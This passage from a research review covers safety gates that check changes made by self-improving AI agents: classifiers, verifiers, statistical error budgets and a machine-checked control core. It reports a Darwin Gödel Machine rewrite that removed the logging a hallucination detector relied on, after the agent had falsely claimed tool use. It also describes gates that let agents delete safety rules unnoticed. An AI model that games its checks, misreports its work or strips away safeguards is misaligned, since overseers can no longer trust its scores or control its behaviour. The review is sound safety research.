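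In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. They argue that a designer can still build infinitely many aligned systems from a finite set of operations that are proven to be aligned. They therefore want alignment to come from the architecture instead of from a test applied afterwards, and they also require that the system always stops.

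In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that this secures only one fixed system at a time. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He also argues that a supervising AI wouldn't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

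The theorem appears to be correct, but the conclusion goes too far. An agent that can adopt only changes accepted by a sound gate stays safe through any number of them, and its behaviour can keep changing. The pump's agent could load a new program every day as long as each one went through the routine that removes "full speed". The gate also doesn't have to be as capable as the proposer, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and counts it as a sacrifice of generality. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an agent that forgoes unproven changes still counts as general.

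### How risk accumulates

An unsound gate may make mistakes only rarely, but small risks add up over a long series of changes. As with repeated uses of Surge, a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 independent changes gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If the risk instead starts at 0.5 per cent and halves with every change, that chance never exceeds 1 per cent, even if the risks aren't independent. This schedule is demanding, because the risk of the tenth change must already be below 0.001 per cent.

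The first of the two conditions in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* is that the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change have a finite sum. This condition is weak by itself. If the risk is 1 per cent for each of the first 500 changes and zero from then on, the sum is 5, but the chance of never accepting an unsafe change is only about 0.7 per cent. A designer who wants safety must also keep the sum small.

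The second condition, that the probabilities of accepting good changes add up to infinity, is also weaker than it sounds, because "good" here means only safe. A gate that accepts safe changes forever meets the condition even if none of them improves the agent.

### Classifiers against verifiers

The paper argues that sound verifiers can meet both conditions but classifiers can't. A classifier here accepts or rejects a proposed change based on some of its measured features. The main assumption is that any range of feature values that sometimes occurs among safe changes also sometimes occurs among unsafe ones.

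Suppose a classifier gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate that may accept 1 per cent of unsafe changes can accept at most about 9 per cent of safe ones, and lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent reduces that to about 0.3 per cent. As the permitted risk approaches zero, the gate must reject nearly every change.

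Theorem 1 of the paper covers risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1, where *n* is the number of the change. For the two bell curves, its formula implies that a gate which accepts an unsafe change with probability 0.01/*n*² will accept fewer than 0.5 safe changes on average over an endless series, so it will more likely than not accept none. But the paper acknowledges that the risk can shrink more slowly and still have a finite sum, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), and that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. A second theorem limits how much this helps over a finite period. For the same bell curves and a total risk allowance of 1, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps, whereas a verifier can accept about 500,000, according to the paper.

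The gate's verifier only has to measure how far the proposed settings are from the present ones. Suppose that under the pump's present settings the water never comes within 4 centimetres of the rim, and that each unit of distance from those settings can raise the highest water level by at most 20 centimetres. Any settings less than 0.2 away are then safe, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. The guarantee covers only the situations for which someone has established both the 4-centimetre margin and the 20-centimetre limit.

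But this verifier also accepts or rejects changes by a measured feature, which is distance from the present settings. It succeeds because no unsafe settings lie within 0.2 of the present ones, so the overlap assumption is false for distance. A classifier that measured this distance and used 0.2 as its threshold would be the same gate. The contrast seems to be between gates that rely on features shared by safe and unsafe changes and gates that rely on a proof that some region contains no unsafe changes. The theorem is therefore narrower than it looks, though it still gives a good reason to want such a proof.

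The comparison of 87 with 500,000 is also misleading, because it counts accepted changes but ignores their size. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested both kinds of gate on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Each of the 18 classifiers either kept accepting unsafe changes or ended up rejecting almost everything. The verifier correctly accepted all 500 changes it was given, but these were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. When it was tested on changes as large as the classifiers' were, it accepted none.

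A verifier that measures distance from a fixed starting point also confines the agent to a small region, however many changes it accepts. In one test, the robot's performance had risen by about 3 per cent by the time it had used nearly all of the permitted distance. To go further, someone has to test the new settings thoroughly and measure distance from there. Ten rounds of this raised performance by about 10 per cent. The agent's safety then depends heavily on the thorough tests.

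The guarantee also depends on a correct limit on how much a change in the parameters can affect behaviour. Scrivens proves such limits for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but many of the experiments use estimates with a safety factor. In one of five runs with a simulated arm and obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400, which a sound gate would never do. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the limit was also an estimate, and "safe" meant passing a test of 10 prompts. The model passed after 200 training steps. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 versions examined failed the thorough test, and so did the final model.

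## Statistical tests in place of proofs

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave. A proof that a new prompt improves a coding agent would need axioms about the model, the agent's tools and the tasks users will bring, and no one has written such axioms. Developers of self-improving agents therefore run the new version on some tasks and compare its score with the old version's. A few researchers have proved theorems about this comparison, but most of these theorems bound the chance of accepting a useless change and don't cover harm.

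### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and relies on tests, where the original Gödel machine required a proof. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, and the agent changes the code around it, such as its editing tools. Each round runs as follows:

1. The system picks parents from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores.
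2. Each parent modifies its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A new agent doesn't have to score higher than its parent, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better design several generations later. The archive also keeps earlier agents, so a bad change cannot ruin the only copy.

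In the 2025 experiment, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Large gains are therefore possible without proofs. But no theorem limits how often the system accepts a change that scored well only by chance, and choosing the best of many noisy scores favours agents whose scores were raised by chance.

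The test also covers less than Schmidhuber's target theorem, which accounts for everything a rewrite leads to. An agent can score well and still produce poor successors. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this by guiding the search with a measure of the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants.

One of the machine's rewrites defeated a safety check. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and the researchers used a detector that relied on markers in its logs to catch these hallucinations. Liu and Long (2026) recall in *Masked Erosion* that the machine removed the logging that produced the markers. With no markers to check, the detector reported fewer hallucinations and the score went up. The agent could change the evidence on which its score depended, even though it could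 not change the archive or the selection of parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, so their designers have more to protect.

### Spending an error budget

If a gate accepts every candidate that scores higher on a small batch of tasks, a useless change will pass almost half the time. A stricter test might let a useless change through only 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of accepting at least one still grows with the number of proposals.

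*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; since revised) limits the chance that an agent ever accepts a useless or harmful candidate. The designer chooses a total error budget, such as 0.05. Before each test, the agent assigns it part of the budget, which is the highest probability with which that test may accept such a candidate. These parts add up to no more than 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting one is also at most 0.05. The proposer may use everything it learned from earlier tests, as long as the candidate is fixed before the new evidence arrives.

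The simplest way to divide the budget is to halve the amount at each change. The first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0125, and the tenth 0.05/2¹⁰, or about 0.00005. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues instead give test *k* a share of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which falls more slowly and leaves about 0.00045 for the tenth.

One test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly compares the candidate with the current agent on the same task. With a betting fraction of 0.2, each win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The gate accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the candidate's error budget. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A budget of 0.025 requires a wealth of 40, or 21 wins in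 a row. Under the halving schedule, the tenth candidate needs a wealth of 20,480, or 55 wins in a row.

In the first experiment, a program chose among seven settings for calculating 36 integrals, so Wu and colleagues knew exactly how good each setting was. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals. At the looser of two accuracy requirements, a gate that checked only eight sampled tasks accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of sequences. The statistical gate accepted none, and its final success rate was 77.7 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the eight-task gate, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 per cent test, with no lifetime budget, also accepted no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the statistical gate.

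The budget made more difference in simulations with noisy effects. It reduced the share of sequences with a mistake from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. It also made the gate reject more real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate accepted about 0.3 good changes per sequence, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because even the best possible test would detect such a gain less than 15 per cent of the time with the tenth test's share of the budget and 512 comparisons.

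Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate accepted the first change, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in 25,000 new comparisons. It rejected the second, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the new comparisons. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate well. The revised paper no longer counts several earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the plotted bounds didn't support the reported acceptances.

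The theorem concerns performance on a stated objective, and Wu and colleagues say that it does not limit catastrophic losses. If the score is the water level, the gate should accept Bold, which scores higher than the installed program but floods the workshop one day in ten. With the same betting fraction, the gate would need about 50 daily comparisons to establish that Bold scores higher. If it made them on a real pump, the workshop would flood about five times during the test.

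A designer could test for floods directly, but rare harms require a lot of evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program floods the workshop on fewer than 1 per cent of days, the designer needs 299 days without a flood. For the tenth change under the halving schedule, the designer needs nearly 1,000 days.

The agent may also stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can use only a fixed number of new win-or-lose comparisons, and the shares of the budget add up to a finite total, the agent will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. Their bound on the number of changes is far too large to predict when the agent will stop. An agent could avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for later changes, but the amount needed would keep growing.

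### Limiting what the agent can become

Collecting new evidence for every change takes a lot of work, so a designer may want to reuse the same test data. But the agent may eventually find a version that fits those data by chance. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when an agent that changes its own learning method can still learn reliably from examples.

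Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, consider the rules "run the pump if the gauge reads below *c*", with one rule for each value of *c*. These rules can give a single reading either label. But given two different readings, no value of *c* runs the pump at the higher one and leaves it off at the lower one, so the capacity is 1. A family has infinite capacity if there is no limit to the size of the sets it can label in every possible way.

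Wang and colleagues combine all the families of rules that the agent could reach by modifying itself. Their main theorem states that the agent keeps a standard learning guarantee if and only if this combined family has finite capacity. Under that guarantee, a certain number of examples, which doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, is enough to come close to the best rule in the family with high probability. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because infinitely many families can together have infinite capacity even if each contains only one fixed rule and so has a capacity of 0.

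Requiring an agent to prove that each change is an improvement does not prevent its capacity from growing without limit. In one model, the agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. If utility rewards both capacity and fit to the data seen so far, every step can be a proven improvement while capacity keeps growing, and the guarantee is lost. This result depends on the reward for capacity. Without that reward, an agent might still add capacity whenever doing so improves the fit, but it would not be certain to continue forever.

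Their remedy, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a change only if it meets two conditions:

- The error on a separate set of validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which any measured error is likely to be wrong, and τ is the improvement the designer requires.
- The new family of rules stays inside a larger family, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, whose capacity is at most K.

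Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the agent accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 0.05. If the measured error falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the true error was at least 0.18 before the change and is at most 0.17 after it. The true error therefore falls by at least 0.01 with every accepted change. If the true error starts at 0.20 and the best rule in the permitted family has a true error of 0.05, the agent can make at most 15 changes. It can use the same validation examples for all of them, because ε bounds the gap between measured and true error for every rule in the family at once.

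This may require an impractical amount of data. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 0.02 for a family with a capacity of 10,000 takes about 25 million validation examples. The theorem also covers the worst possible distribution of data, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well in practice. The theorem applies a classical result about learning to the combined family, and the new part is identifying that family as the one to limit.

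The Two-Gate rule certifies a lower prediction error, which reduces harm only if the errors counted are the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues add that the gate must stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the same limit on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved how to enforce this.

### Certificates around a frozen model

The theorem also assumes that the examples come from a fixed source that the agent doesn't influence. But an agent that acts in the world changes the data it will see later, and it may write its own tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to keep this feedback manageable by limiting what the agent can change. The language model stays frozen. The agent can adjust a small adapter, which in these experiments is a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions. It can also edit the harness,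 which includes the prompt, tools and step limits.

To test a change to the harness, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the average gain. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that the gate can check it after every result without increasing the chance of error. The gate then subtracts from this bound a penalty for how much the change has shifted the distribution of rewards. It accepts the change if the difference is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so even a valid certificate may permit a slight loss. Each test uses part of a fixed error budget, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

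The certified quantity is again performance, here the reward for progress on a programming task. Sengupta uses published statistical methods and says nobody has proved that they remain valid in combination when the agent influences its own data. The lifetime guarantee for this design is therefore a conjecture.

Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks from a version of SWE-bench. With GPT-5.5, it solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for a control that had the same surrounding software but none of the new algorithms. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 instead of 24. Sengupta had switched off the gate for harness changes to save time, so these results don't show its effect. In a separate run with only that gate switched on, the gate accepted no changes, which made the configuration effectively the same as that of the control that solved 29 tasks, but the agent solved 36. This seven-task difference suggests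 that gains of four or five may be largely noise.

### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

Changes to the text around a model can be harmful even when the model itself is frozen. Work by So and colleagues shows how a gate can let an agent delete its safety rules one at a time, even if nothing bad happens during the tests.

Suppose the pump's program has two separate checks against overfilling, and each fails independently on one day in a thousand. With both, the workshop floods about once in a million days. A rewrite that removes one check and saves a little electricity makes floods a thousand times as likely, but there would still be a 96 per cent chance of seeing no flood in a 40-day test. Because the remaining safeguard hides the effect, So and colleagues call this kind of deletion "masked".

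In their first environment, AppWorld, an agent keeps notes of several users' passwords and must not use one person's login for another. Four written rules guard against this. With the DeepSeek model they mainly used, two of the rules were each enough on their own. In the second, OpsSim, an agent deletes old files and must not remove any still in use. They measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four rules in each environment, then ran 411 self-improvement loops with ten kinds of gate. In 393 of the loops, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen rule, and the gate usually evaluated the result on 40 tasks.

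The table shows results for AppWorld, with six loops per gate. An agent counts as unprotected if it causes harm on more than 5 per cent of the tasks designed to tempt it. The margin, which starts at 2, is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the agent unprotected. The last column shows how often the final agents misused passwords when So and colleagues replaced the model with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B.

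| What the gate requires | Loops ending unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| More tasks solved, low harm in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, still safe after losing any one rule | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| A statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

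Checking for harm kept the agents safe with the original model but didn't preserve the spare safeguards, and losing them mattered with a weaker model. That model relied mainly on the rule that labels each password with its owner, which the original model could do without. With two stronger models, agents from looser gates and those from the significance test differed by only about 2.5 percentage points. The harm therefore depends on someone reusing the agent with a weaker model without checking it again.

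The significance test did best in AppWorld because deleting a rule there brought almost no real gain, so most apparent gains were due to chance. When safeguards lower performance, the same test can lead to their removal. In a version of OpsSim that allowed only three steps per task, the DeepSeek agent solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100 per cent with none. The significance test accepted deletions because the gains were real, and 7 of 12 loops ended unprotected.

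More evidence can make a gate more likely to approve removing a safeguard. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 per cent, all six agents kept it if the gates tested 20 tasks, but all six lost it if the gates tested 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the gain from removing it. Statistical Gödel Machines would probably have the same problem if their objective counted only completed tasks, since stronger evidence would make them more likely to certify the removal.

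*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes a gate that also looks for cases where a change fails and checks that the agent can still do what it could do before. This should catch changes that break something, but a masked deletion could still pass because it breaks nothing yet.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first stopped the agent from editing safety rules. This preserved the rules in all four loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, but one of these agents added advice elsewhere against "extra profile/account checks". The second remedy (fourth row of the table) removed each remaining rule in turn and checked that the agent stayed safe. In OpsSim this kept every loop protected but reduced task success by 35 percentage points. It also checked only whether rules were present, so it let an agent weaken a rule's wording.

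Most of these experiments used deliberately proposed deletions, so they show how gates respond, not how often real systems lose safeguards. In another experiment, So and colleagues ran an existing optimizer, GEPA, without modifying it. All three resulting agents kept their password rules word for word, but two gained an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. With the weaker model, one of these two misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40. The original agent never did in 80 runs.

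### A machine-checked core

A designer can also keep the most important safeguard outside the part of the system that changes, and prove a property of that safeguard. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) attempts this for a software system called Antahkarana. Every action must pass through a "control ring", which issues a single-use token for each action it approves. The components that act on the world accept only actions with a matching token. The paper's central claim is that no action can bypass this check.

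Soni built a simplified model of the approval process and had a program check all 291 states the model can reach. No action occurred without a valid token in any of them. Soni then broke the model on purpose, and the program found a way to bypass the token check in four steps, which shows that it can detect at least this failure. The results also cover two other properties: a paused or stopped process takes no further action, and nobody can use a token twice.

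This safety guarantee holds for the model and doesn't depend on any score. But it shows only that the ring approved each action. The program that rates each action's risk uses learned components, and Soni leaves it out of the model. If that program had no information about the pressure in the inlet pipe, the ring could approve Surge and issue a valid token.

The software must also match the model. Soni compares the two by replaying recorded actions, and reports that the model accepted one million legal sequences and rejected one sequence that bypassed the check. But the million sequences were synthetic, so they don't rule out a path in the real code that nobody recorded. Soni also emphasizes that the core properties held through six later releases. If the model of the core stayed the same, checking the properties again would give the same answer, so the useful evidence is whether the new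 code still matched the model.

The system can tighten its own rules automatically, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. This prevents it from gradually giving itself more freedom, though a stricter rule can also cause harm, for example by blocking the command that opens an emergency drain. A separate gate accepts a change meant to improve the system's abilities only if the gain is verified and the change passes an adversarial test. Soni checked the gate's logic for all 72 combinations of inputs in another small model, but this doesn't establish that the measured gain is real or that the adversarial test is thorough. In one experiment, a small language model's accuracy rose from 20 to 70 per cent, and the gate rejected a change that only made the model more confident.

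Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests. Soni also announces a public challenge for outside attackers and a trial in regular use, but neither was complete when the paper appeared in July 2026.
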